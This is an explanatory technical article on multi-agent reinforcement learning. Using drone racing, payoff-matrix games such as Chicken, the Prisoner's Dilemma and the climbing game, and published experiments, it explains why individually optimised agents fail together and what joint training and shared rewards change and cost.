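# Why reinforcement-learning agents optimised individually can fail together, and what joint training changes

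## Training alone, training together and training for a shared reward

Racing drones that each fly a near-perfect lap alone often collide when they start together. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports an 85% probability of a collision at the first gate in simulated races between four drones trained alone.

The drones had learned to fly by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its decisions by trial and error. Engineers who build physical machines have mostly trained such agents one at a time. An agent optimised alone can do badly in warehouses, on roads and in shared airspace, where there are other agents. One remedy is to let agents practise with one another. Another is to reward them for a common result instead of an individual one. Either is possible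 without the other, though both may be called "joint training". The best results in drone racing came from practice among rival agents that shared no reward.

### One agent and its reward

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward along with the next state. The rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. Many policies assign a probability to each action and draw one at random according to those probabilities.

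The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Geles and colleagues set γ to 0.985 for drones that choose an action 50 times a second, so a reward one second away keeps about 47% of its value and a reward five seconds away (roughly one lap) keeps about 2%. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events in the environment and the policy's own random choices.

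A policy can learn about a danger only if the danger occurs in training and the reward reflects it. In the same drone races, the reward has four running terms: progress towards the next gate, a penalty for rapid rotation, a penalty for flying very close to an opponent and a small bonus for race position. Every collision brings a further penalty and usually ends the episode, though the flight continues after one in ten collisions between drones, picked at random.

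### Several agents: the Markov game

With more than one agent, the standard model is the Markov game. All agents act in one environment, whose next state depends on the present state and on everybody's actions, and each agent has a reward function of its own. In the notation of *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), slightly simplified, the expected return of agent i is

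$$J^i(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r^i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n$ are the policies of the n agents, $t$ counts time steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s_t$ is the state at step t, and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of all the agents' actions at that step. The function $r^i$ gives agent i's reward for that state and those actions. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over starting states, chance events and every agent's random choices. In a race of fixed length, the sum stops at the last step.

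As the bracket on the left shows, agent i's return depends on all n policies, although the agent controls only $\pi^i$. Other agents can change its reward directly, for example when a rival takes the lead and the position bonus, or change the states it reaches, for example when a rival is already in the gate.

In the game of Chicken, an example Murphy (2024) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, a driver's best policy depends on the other driver's policy. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either stays on course or swerves. If both swerve, each gets 6. If one stays and the other swerves, the one who stays gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both stay, they crash and get 0. Game theorists call the policy that does best against a given set of other policies the best response. Here, the best response is to stay against a driver who stays less than a third of the time, and to swerve against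 one who stays more often than that.

The reward functions determine the type of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-reward game, every agent receives the same reward. All other games are general-sum, and agents in them "may have competing objectives" (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A drone race is general-sum even though only one drone can win, because a mid-air collision hurts both drones involved.

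### PPO

Most experiments on these questions train agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and records what happens. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. The update makes an action more probable if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated (a positive "advantage") and less probable if it led to a lower one. PPO passes over the same batch of experience several times, which reduces the data it needs but can change the policy too much based on too little data. It therefore clips the objective. With the usual setting of 0.2, if the old policy chose an action with a positive advantage half the time, raising its probability above 60% brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks,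 scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any similar limit.

Nothing in PPO refers to other agents, so a designer can run it on a lone drone, on four drones at once with a separate copy for each (independent PPO), or on one drone among opponents whose policies are fixed. Geles and colleagues used PPO for all five training set-ups they compared, so differences in their results do not come from a change of algorithm.

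### Five ingredients of joint training

Joint training, in the broad sense, is any training in which other agents are present. It can vary in whether the agent can observe the others, whether they learn at the same time, whether all the agents share a reward, and whether the partners change between episodes.

Training usually introduces collisions between agents and observations of other agents at the same time, but it can introduce one without the other. Geles and colleagues began the multi-agent training of their drones with opponents that were invisible and could not collide with them. Later the opponents became solid and visible, and each drone received the relative position and velocity of every rival. An agent that can collide with others but cannot observe them might learn to avoid crowded places, but it could hardly learn to dodge a particular neighbour.

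Training setups also differ in whether the other agents are still learning. In co-training, several agents learn in the same episodes. The simplest form is independent learning, in which each agent applies a single-agent algorithm to its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. In fictitious self-play, only one agent learns, and it trains against stored earlier versions of itself. The method is named after fictitious play, in which each player tracks how often its opponents have made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. Murphy gives the example of an opponent who has shown rock 60% of the time, against whom one should play paper more often. The drone version saves a copy of the learner every 100 training iterations, about 55 copies in all, and picks opponents from among them, favouring recent ones.

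League-play widens the choice of opponents. In the drone experiments, three quarters of the opponents sampled were still past versions of the learner, and the rest came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had trained alone to minimise lap time, and sixteen came from various stages of an independent-learning run. The approach follows AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II by training against a league of agents with different styles and skill levels.

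A shared reward means that every member of a team receives one team reward in full. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the cooperative case this way. An individual reward is computed for one agent, whatever goes into the computation. Four drones that use the same reward formula therefore have individual rewards, since each receives its own number. The bonus for race position is also individual, although it depends on what the rivals do. Sharing a reward makes it difficult to work out how much each agent's actions contributed to the team's result, a problem called credit assignment.

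| Training method | Others present | Others observable | Learning at the same time | Shared reward | Varied partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent training | No | No | No | No | No |
| Independent learning | Yes | Usually | Yes | Optional | No, though the partners change as they learn |
| Fictitious self-play | Yes | Usually | No, one learner and frozen opponents | No in the drone races | Partly, earlier versions of the learner |
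| League-play | Yes | Usually | No, one learner and frozen opponents | No in the drone races | Yes, earlier versions plus a pool of other policies |
| Shared-reward team training | Yes | Usually, at least in part | Usually | Yes | Only if the designer adds them |

Shared reward is marked "optional" in the row for independent learning because agents that learn separately can still be trained for the same reward, although people sometimes treat the two as opposites. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran independent PPO on a cooperative benchmark in which a team of units with a shared reward fights a built-in computer opponent. Independent PPO matched or outperformed the leading methods that estimate one joint value for the whole team.

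Centralised training is a further choice, separate from those in the table. Training uses information about all the agents, typically by giving it to the critic, while each agent later acts on its own observations. This does not require a shared reward, though the two are easily confused. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones with critics that received the states of both. They also wrote a single objective for the pair and classed the race as a decentralised Markov decision process, a label that often implies a team with one reward. But the reward was competitive, with 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. The reward function is therefore a safer guide than the label to whether agents share a reward.

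The table also shows that three ingredients (presence, observation and variety) change at once between single-agent training and league-play. The reward terms for proximity and race position start to matter as well, so a better result for league-play does not show which change was responsible. The step from fictitious self-play to league-play adds only the pool. Pasumarti and colleagues instead crossed two factors, training with or without a competitor and using either a reward for steady progress or a sparse reward for race results. One of their comparisons therefore keeps the sparse reward formula and changes only the number of drones, although the formula's bonus for leading has little effect when a drone trains without a competitor.

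### What counts as doing well

"Performance", like "joint training", can mean several things. Own speed, usually average lap time, measures how well an agent does the task when nothing gets in its way. Win rate measures success against particular opponents and can change when the opponents do. Pasumarti and colleagues count a race in which both drones crash as a draw, so two rivals' win rates need not add up to 100%. Race completion is the share of the race that a drone flies before a collision ends it. In Geles and colleagues' races, the full distance was three laps, or 21 gates.

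The team total is the sum of all the agents' payoffs, or their score on a shared task. In Chicken, when one driver gets the highest individual payoff of 7, the team total is 9, compared with 12 when both drivers swerve.

Agents that learn together can settle on a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, that works only if all of them follow it. They may therefore perform worse with partners they did not train with. The usual test for this is cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs.

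A training method can raise one of these measures and lower another. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races run by Geles and colleagues, drones trained alone had the fastest average lap, 4.93 seconds, and the largest share of first places, but they failed to finish most of their races. Drones trained by league-play were 0.03 seconds slower per lap and had the highest race completion of any method. Which method is better depends on the scoring, and the researchers concede that drones trained alone might be the right choice where only first place counts. Independent learners from the same training run avoided each other almost perfectly, having settled on complementary racing lines, but when each policy raced copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%.

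### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether joint training repairs the failures of agents trained alone includes mathematical proofs, simulated races and trials with real machines. Proofs establish what must happen under stated assumptions. For example, fictitious play converges in finite two-player zero-sum games, but that theorem does not apply to a four-drone race, which has more players and is not zero-sum. Simulated races can be repeated thousands of times under equal conditions, which makes small differences measurable, but errors in the simulator affect the results. Geles and colleagues call their own model of the air beneath a drone a very coarse approximation. Trials with real machines show whether a policy still works with real air, delays and hardware, but they usually involve very few runs. Pasumarti and colleagues flew three real races per pairing.

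Experiments that change only the reward, keeping the agents and the task the same, can isolate the effect of sharing a reward in that task, but they don't show how large the effect would be in another. Testing agents with unfamiliar partners can reveal skills that work only with the partners they trained with, but a good result covers only the kinds of partner the experimenters included. Experiments with language-model agents extend this research to systems that interact through text. However, these models have already learned from a great deal of human writing about cooperation and conflict, and it is hard to separate the effects of that from the effects of later training.

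## Three reasons why agents that do well alone do badly together

Two agents that each perform well alone can fail together because neither trained with other agents, because each formed habits that suit only certain partners, or because their rewards conflict. These problems need different solutions. Training with other agents supplies the missing experience, but it doesn't make an agent's habits fit those of a partner it hasn't trained with. If the rewards conflict, training together may even make the agents better at harming each other.

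An invented example helps separate the causes. Two identical drones reach a narrow gate at the same moment. Each must commit to the fast inside line or the slower outside line before it can tell what the other is doing. In each cell, the first number is drone 1's reward and the second is drone 2's.

| | Drone 2 inside | Drone 2 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 inside | −10, −10 (crash) | 10, 8 |
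| Drone 1 outside | 8, 10 | 8, 8 |

### Missing experience

A drone alone at the gate gets 10 on the inside line and 8 on the outside, so it correctly learns to fly inside. When two such drones reach the gate together, both fly inside, crash and lose 10 each. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000 would not change what they learn, because a drone that trains alone never collides with another. The drones in the simulated races collided at the first gate for the same reason. Geles and colleagues found that drones unaware of their opponents chose identical racing lines.

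Let p be the probability that the other drone flies inside. The outside line is worth 8 whatever p is, while the inside line is worth

$$10(1-p)-10p = 10-20p.$$

Inside is therefore the better choice only if p is below 0.1. Solo training in effect sets p to zero, so it produces a best response to a rival that is absent or almost always gives way.

Training with another drone fixes this, but the result depends on the other drone's policy. A drone that trains against a solo-trained rival faces p = 1 and learns to fly outside. The two then pass safely and together collect 18 points. If an engineer retrains both drones this way, each against a copy of the old solo policy, both learn to fly outside and together collect 16. They still avoid a crash, but they score less because each trained against a policy that the other no longer uses.

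### Conventions

If the drones learn together instead, there are two stable patterns, one with drone 1 inside and drone 2 outside, and the other with the positions reversed. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither drone can gain by changing only its own policy. Each pattern earns 18 points in total, an average of 9 per drone, and with identical drones, only chance in early training decides which pattern they learn.

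In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied a game in which two agents each chose between two actions. Each agent received 10 if their choices matched and nothing if they did not. Independent learners coordinated within a few dozen rounds, and over 100 trials they settled on each of the two matching pairs about half the time.

A convention works well until the partner changes. The drone that learned "inside" performed perfectly with its training partner, but when it races its own copy, they crash and score −10 each. Two copies of the drone that learned "outside" do better, scoring 8 each, but neither takes the fast line. The independent learners of Geles and colleagues had the same problem when they raced their own copies.

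Now take drone 1 from one training run and drone 2 from another, where each run settled on one of the two patterns at random. All four combinations are equally probable: a crash, two successful splits and a pass in which both fly outside. The average reward per drone is

$$\frac{-10+9+9+8}{4}=4,$$

against 9 within a run. Almost all of the loss comes from the quarter of pairings that crash. Cross-play tests measure this kind of loss in trained systems.

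If both drones use the same policy and fly inside with probability p, neither can gain by changing its own policy only when the two lines have the same expected value. This means 10 − 20p = 8, so p = 0.1. Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium, "mixed" because each drone chooses at random. The drones split in 18% of passes, both fly outside in 81%, and crash in 1%. Each averages 8, which is 1 less than under a settled convention and no more than a drone would earn by always flying outside. About four fifths of the loss relative to the convention comes from passes where both fly outside, and the rest comes from crashes.

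Choosing p to benefit both drones hardly helps. The best common value, 0.05, brings each drone 8.05. Even a fully shared reward can't raise that figure as long as the two drones run the same policy and nothing distinguishes their situations.

Identical agents need something to break the symmetry between them. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) often trained one network for a whole team and gave it each agent's identity as an extra input, so that it could behave differently for different agents. At the gate, a rule such as "the drone on the left takes the inside line" would bring an average of 9, even between copies. But this rule is still a convention, and a drone trained under the opposite rule would fly into one that follows it.

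Code can also introduce conventions unintentionally. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained pairs of predators to chase pairs of prey on a grid. In the usual implementation of one of their methods, an agent that rated several actions equally took the first one in the list, a move to the right, so agents tended to move the same way. On the larger of the two grids, replacing this rule with a random choice reversed which learning method looked faster in four of six settings. When both predators used the first-in-list rule, one's moves also revealed more about the other's. This could be mistaken for teamwork, but the pair gained nothing from hunting together.

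### Conflicting incentives

At the gate, once the drones have settled on a pattern, neither can do better by breaking it. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by a choice that leaves all worse off if all make it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use:

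| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 4 if its partner cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if its partner defects. Two agents that each maximise their own reward in a single round therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. More experience of the partner does not change this, because defection gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. Repeated rounds can change that if agents can respond to a partner's earlier moves. There is a large literature on how reciprocity sustains cooperation, but the agents have to learn to reciprocate first.

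Leibo and colleagues define the social dilemma more broadly, with four letters for an agent's payoff: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, S for cooperating with a defector and T for defecting against a cooperator. A game is a social dilemma if

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,\qquad \text{and}\quad T>R\ \text{ or }\ P>S.$$

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection and better than being exploited. The third rules out games in which the pair would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. The last requires a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear of a defecting partner (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, while Chicken has only greed. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together gives the highest payoff but hunting alone is safer, so the only motive to defect is fear, and an agent sure that its partner would cooperate would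 do the same.

The gate example fails the test. If flying outside counts as cooperation, R and S are both 8, so a drone that gives way loses nothing if the other does not. 2R is also only 16, while T + S is 18. The crashes come from missing experience or clashing conventions rather than selfish rewards.

In a race or a warehouse, no single action is labelled "defect". An agent acts many times, sees only part of what the other is doing, and can cooperate to different degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels to whole policies. They choose a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and count policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting. They estimate R, P, S and T by playing the policies against each other and averaging the returns. If the estimates satisfy the inequalities from some starting state, the Markov game is a sequential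 social dilemma.

In Gathering, one of their two test games, two agents collect apples on a grid for a reward of 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hits earn no reward themselves, but removing a rival gives the agent time alone with the apples. Two independent learners trained together for 40 million steps. They learned to fire often where apples grew back slowly or removed agents stayed out for long. When training changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it. The agents therefore learned to attack through ample practice with each other. In most of the settings that qualified as a dilemma, the estimated payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

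The second game, Wolfpack, gives two wolves a larger reward if both are near the prey when one catches it. Its estimated payoffs also included Prisoner's Dilemmas, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of the skills involved, since aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pack is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table does not include that difficulty. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later.

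These results come from small two-player grid games and one type of learning algorithm. The payoff estimates depend on the policies chosen to represent cooperation, which in Gathering came from worlds where apples were plentiful or agents were removed only briefly. A policy that cooperates but retaliates might give different estimates. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that practice alone will remove a conflict of interest. A designer has to change what the agents gain, for instance by mixing some of the partner's reward into each agent's own.

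### The climbing game: failure with identical rewards

Even agents with identical rewards can train together and end up with a poor result, as Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows. Both agents receive the number in the cell, so their interests don't conflict. The averages show each action's average reward against a partner that chooses at random.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C | Average for agent 1 |
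|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Average for agent 2 | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best joint choice is for both agents to choose A, which earns 11. But both agents explore early in training, so A looks like the worst of the three actions to agent 1 and the second worst to agent 2. Both prefer C, so they begin by earning 5.

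The agents do not stay on C. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) describe the steps in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. While agent 2 mostly plays C, agent 1 finds that B earns 6 and switches to it. Agent 2 then finds that B earns 7 and switches too. Claus and Boutilier observed this climb from 5 to 6 to 7, where it stops. Once both agents play B, one that tries A alone gets −30, so the pair can reach 11 only if both switch to A at once. Agent 1 would prefer A only if its partner already chose A more than about 61% of the time (assuming the partner divided its other choices equally between B and C).

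Researchers call the hidden optimum a shadowed equilibrium. Relative overgeneralisation is the pull towards actions that do fairly well with any partner. The result resembles a convention, except that both agents would do better under a different one.

Knowing more about the partner's actions does not always help. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned a separate value for every pair of actions. These agents could learn that both playing A was worth 11, but they chose actions by averaging the values over what they expected the partner to do, and they behaved much like independent learners. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same weakness in centralised training, where a critic that takes in both agents' actions gives, on average, the same policy update as a separate critic for each agent.

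Newer algorithms mostly have the same problem. Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine of them on the climbing game for 25 rounds at a time, where perfect play earns 275, or 11 a round. Four of the nine, including independent PPO and its version with a centralised critic, earned 175, or 7 a round, in each of five training runs. The others averaged between 170 and 195. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each of its own actions, had the highest average, 195, which is what one run at 11 a round and four at 7 would produce. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game to test whether an algorithm can escape the lower equilibrium.

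The size of the penalty for failing to coordinate strongly affects whether agents find the best joint choice. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 10 if they both choose the same good action, of which there are two, and 2 if they both choose the safe action. If they choose different good actions they receive a penalty k, and any other combination earns 0. With a partner who chooses at random, each good action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the safe action looks better once k falls below −8. Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms on this game, and with no penalty all nine found or nearly found the optimum. At k = −25, the smallest nonzero penalty they tried, all nine settled for about 2 a round.

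One remedy is to make learners optimistic, so that they give less weight to bad results, which the partner's exploration may have caused. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that an update of this kind achieves the full 275 in the climbing game and optimal play in the penalty game with k as low as −100. But optimism can mislead agents when rewards are random. Palmer and colleagues describe a version of the climbing game in which the agents receive 14 or 0 with equal probability when both choose B. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best result will prefer this to a certain 11.

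Agents also coordinate better when they can see each other's choices. Palmer and colleagues built the climbing game into a grid world in which two firefighters must each make one irrevocable choice. Existing optimistic methods mostly found good joint policies in a layout where the agents could observe each other choosing, but found worse ones in a layout where they couldn't. Their own algorithm, which discards episodes with unusually low returns for the kind of choice made, reached the optimum in both layouts.

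### Non-stationarity

In the climbing game, the best action for agent 1 changes during training. C is best while its partner explores at random, but B is best once the partner has moved to C. This problem, called non-stationarity, arises whenever several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Single-agent algorithms such as Q-learning have proofs that their estimates approach the true value of each action. Those proofs assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, so they don't apply here.

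At the gate, if the other drone's probability of flying inside rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the value of the inside line falls from 9 to 6, though the gate is the same. Two drones that adjust at the same moment can also keep switching lines together. If both fly outside, each finds that inside would have earned more reward, so both switch and crash. Each then finds that outside would have been better, and both switch back. Each drone responds correctly to its rival's last choice, but the rival switches at the same time. In practice, small random differences between learners usually break the cycle.

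Reusing old experience makes non-stationarity a bigger problem. Many Q-learning methods do this to reduce the amount of new data they need, but some of the old records describe partners that have since changed their behaviour. PPO learns from recent experience and largely avoids this. In Papoudakis and colleagues' simulated warehouse with four robots, independent Q-learning scored 0.7 and independent PPO scored 31.8. Non-stationarity probably explains only part of that gap, because rewards in the warehouse are rare, the PPO agents trained on ten times as much data, and two Q-learning methods with centralised training also scored below 1.

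Non-stationarity does not always prevent agents from settling down. For repeated games with identical rewards, Claus and Boutilier argue that Q-learners will almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action, gradually reduce both their exploration and the size of their updates, and increasingly choose the action that looks best. But the equilibrium may be a bad one, and the fading exploration that lets the agents settle also makes them less and less likely to leave it together. Fictitious self-play reduces non-stationarity by freezing the opponents, although the set of opponents still changes as training adds new copies.

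### When individual optimisation does no harm

If the other agents affect neither an agent's rewards nor the states it reaches, its return depends only on its own policy, and solo training loses nothing. In most real cases, agents do affect each other to some degree. Suppose two solo-trained drones meet at the gate on a share m of their passes and otherwise fly through alone. They average 10 − 20m each, while drones with a perfect convention would average 10 − m. If they meet once in a hundred passes, they lose 0.19 points each by training solo, which is less than 2%. If a crash subtracted 1,000 points instead of 10, the same rate of meeting would wipe out the whole reward. The loss from solo training therefore depends on both how often agents interact and how harmful a bad encounter is, and the harm may matter more for machines that can destroy each other.

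Papoudakis and colleagues compared independent PPO with the version whose critic sees the whole state. With two robots in the smallest warehouse, independent PPO scored 20.2 and the other version scored 21.2. With four robots in the same space, where robots can block each other in the narrow passages, the scores were 31.8 and 49.4. All of these robots trained together for a shared reward, so the comparison shows how much shared information helps under crowding, but not how much performance is lost when robots train alone.

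Individual optimisation is also harmless when each agent's gain is the group's gain and its best action depends little on what the others do. The climbing game meets only the first condition. Gathering came close to meeting both when apples were plentiful. The apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its rival, and even agents that gave great weight to future rewards did not learn to attack.

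In Atif and Atif's predator-prey experiments, where one predator could catch prey without help, individual learning did better than joint learning. The individual learners each had their own reward, while a central method learned values for joint actions from the team's summed reward. Predators trained with the central method took up to 18 steps longer to make two captures, and prey trained with it were caught up to 24 steps sooner. The central method did significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons on the smaller grid and in all 24 on the larger.

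The central method had more to learn because each state had 25 joint actions, compared with 5 actions for an independent learner. It also changed both the reward and the value table at the same time. On the smaller grid, with predators and prey equally fast, sharing the reward and learning joint values each lengthened the chase when both teams used the same method. A capture never required two predators, so the result supports individual learning where teamwork is optional. It does not show what would happen if neither predator could succeed alone.

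## What a shared reward changes in theory, and what it costs

One way to remove a conflict of interest between agents is to mix the team's result into each agent's own reward. For agent i in a team of n, with individual reward $r_i$, the mixed reward is

$$\tilde r_i=(1-w)\,r_i+w\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j .$$

The reward is purely individual at w = 0, while at w = 1 every member receives the team average. The average ranks outcomes in the same order as the team total, so it amounts to a fully shared reward.

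### How much sharing makes helping pay

Suppose each of two agents can help the other, at a cost of 1 to itself and a gain of 3 to its partner. (Adding 1 to every payoff turns this into the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section.) Helping changes the agent's own reward by −1 and the team average by (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Its mixed reward therefore changes by

$$-(1-w)+w=2w-1,$$

which is positive only if w is above 0.5. The partner's choice does not enter the calculation, so above 0.5 helping is always the better choice and the dilemma disappears.

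In a team of ten agents, each able to help one other on the same terms, an act of help raises the team average by only 2/10. The helper's mixed reward changes by −(1 − w) + 0.2w = 1.2w − 1, which is positive only if w is above about 0.83. With n agents the threshold is n/(n + 2), or 0.98 for a team of a hundred. The threshold rises because averaging divides the same total gain among more agents.

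In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) have agents commit in advance to give away part of their future rewards. They ask how much each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. With the payoffs above and equal transfers to everyone, each agent can keep at most 3/4 of its reward when there are two agents and 1/4 when there are ten. These limits are equivalent to the thresholds above, because the mixed reward leaves an agent with a share 1 − w + w/n of its own reward.

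If each agent depends on only a few others, equal transfers give away more reward than necessary. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each can help only one neighbour. Willis and colleagues show that each can keep 3/4 of its reward, however large the ring, if the remaining quarter goes to the agent whose help it depends on. An agent that helps gives up 1, of which it would have kept 0.75, and receives a quarter of its neighbour's gain of 3, which is also 0.75. If the transfer is any larger, the agent gains by helping. If an agent's influence on others instead halves with each step of distance, the share it can keep never falls below 3/7, and it needs to transfer reward only to its two nearest neighbours. But if help benefits all the others equally, no other transfers work better than equal ones, and the share that agents can keep shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

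These calculations need a payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues instead estimated the threshold by training seven agents with PPO in grid worlds. They first trained the agents on individual rewards, adding players one at a time, and then lowered the share that each agent kept. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never return once it is bare. Groups of two to four harvested with restraint, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. The seven agents collected 295 apples on average when each kept 33% of its own rewards, and 540 when each kept 29%. For the mixed reward, the threshold is therefore a w of about 0.78 to 0.82.

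In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the threshold was slightly higher, between 0.82 and 0.88. In one recorded run, an agent learned to clean full time and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples. Both estimates rest on five training runs per setting and a coarse set of values for w, and they depend on which policies agents learn with PPO. In a third game, sharing slightly lowered the total reward, and Willis and colleagues concluded that the game was not a dilemma, because even a selfish agent did better in the long run by picking the mushrooms that benefited everyone. Agents trained with PPO learned to do this only when players were added gradually during training.

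### Sharing and the stag hunt

Sharing can also help in the Stag Hunt, even though it leaves that game's best outcome as it was. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give each agent a weight α on its partner's reward and 1 − α on its own. With two agents, α = 0.5 is a fully shared reward. Let h be the payoff to each agent if both hunt, g the payoff for hunting alone, c the payoff for foraging while the partner hunts, and m the payoff if both forage, with h > c ≥ m > g. An agent does better by hunting if the probability that its partner hunts is above

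$$p^*=\frac{(m-g)-\alpha(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}.$$

Since c is larger than g, this threshold falls as α rises. If h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if its partner hunts more than 75% of the time. With a fully shared reward, the threshold falls to 37.5%.

The threshold affects which behaviour the agents learn. If both start with estimates above it, both hunt, each sees the other hunt, and their estimates rise further. If both start below it, they settle on foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the learning rule. When each agent's starting estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, both agents start above the threshold in about 6% of selfish pairs, compared with 39% of pairs with a shared reward.

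The theorem also applies when a designer controls only one agent. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of the two-player game, changing one agent's reward worked almost as well as changing both. One altered agent had little influence when five agents each played with all the others, but a great deal when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner can exploit an altered agent if the game turns out to be a social dilemma.

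### What sharing leaves unsettled

At the narrow gate, sharing the reward changes the drones' payoffs from 10 and 8 to 9 and 9 under either convention. This removes their conflict over which drone gets the inside line, but gives them no reason to prefer one convention to the other.

Willis and colleagues analyse a three-player game with the same difficulty. The total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate, so there are three equally good outcomes, one for each possible defector. Equal transfers can make all three stable but cannot select one, because they are the same for every player. Unequal transfers can select one if the players agree beforehand who will defect, but that agreement is itself a convention.

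A shared reward can also leave a team in a poor equilibrium, as the climbing game showed. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested another case, the weak-link game, in which five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each agent receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If everyone chooses 2 and one agent then moves to 3, the lowest effort is still 2 and that agent's reward falls by 1. The team's total reward falls too, so sharing rewards gives the agent no incentive to move. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents gave weight to the group's average reward and the multiple was high.

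### The cost in noise

A shared reward adds randomness from the other agents to each agent's learning signal. Suppose the team reward is the sum of N independent terms, one per agent, each with variance σ², and an agent's action affects only its own term. Variances of independent terms add, so the team reward has variance Nσ² and standard deviation √N σ. The effect of the agent's action is the same size as it would be under an individual reward, but the noise is √N times larger. Because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, the agent needs about N times as many samples to detect that effect.

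For example, suppose one action is better than another by 1 on average, and σ = 2. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.25, an agent that sees only its own term needs 2 × 4/0.25² = 128 trials of each action. If it sees only the sum of a hundred such terms, it needs 12,800. Using the team average instead of the sum does not help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor. A critic can subtract the part of the reward it can predict from the state, but the noise from the other agents' random choices remains. Sharing rewards only between neighbours, as in the ring, adds fewer noisy terms.

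Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of an agent's policy update as roughly

$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}}+(N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}},$$

following earlier work by Kuba and colleagues. They measured it in a one-step game in which agents share the cost of overloaded resources. It rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. That is a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, somewhat steeper than the formula predicts, perhaps because the agents' effects on an overloaded resource are not independent. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument for agents that observe only part of the state: unless an agent's advantage reflects its own contribution alone, the contributions of others add variance to its update.

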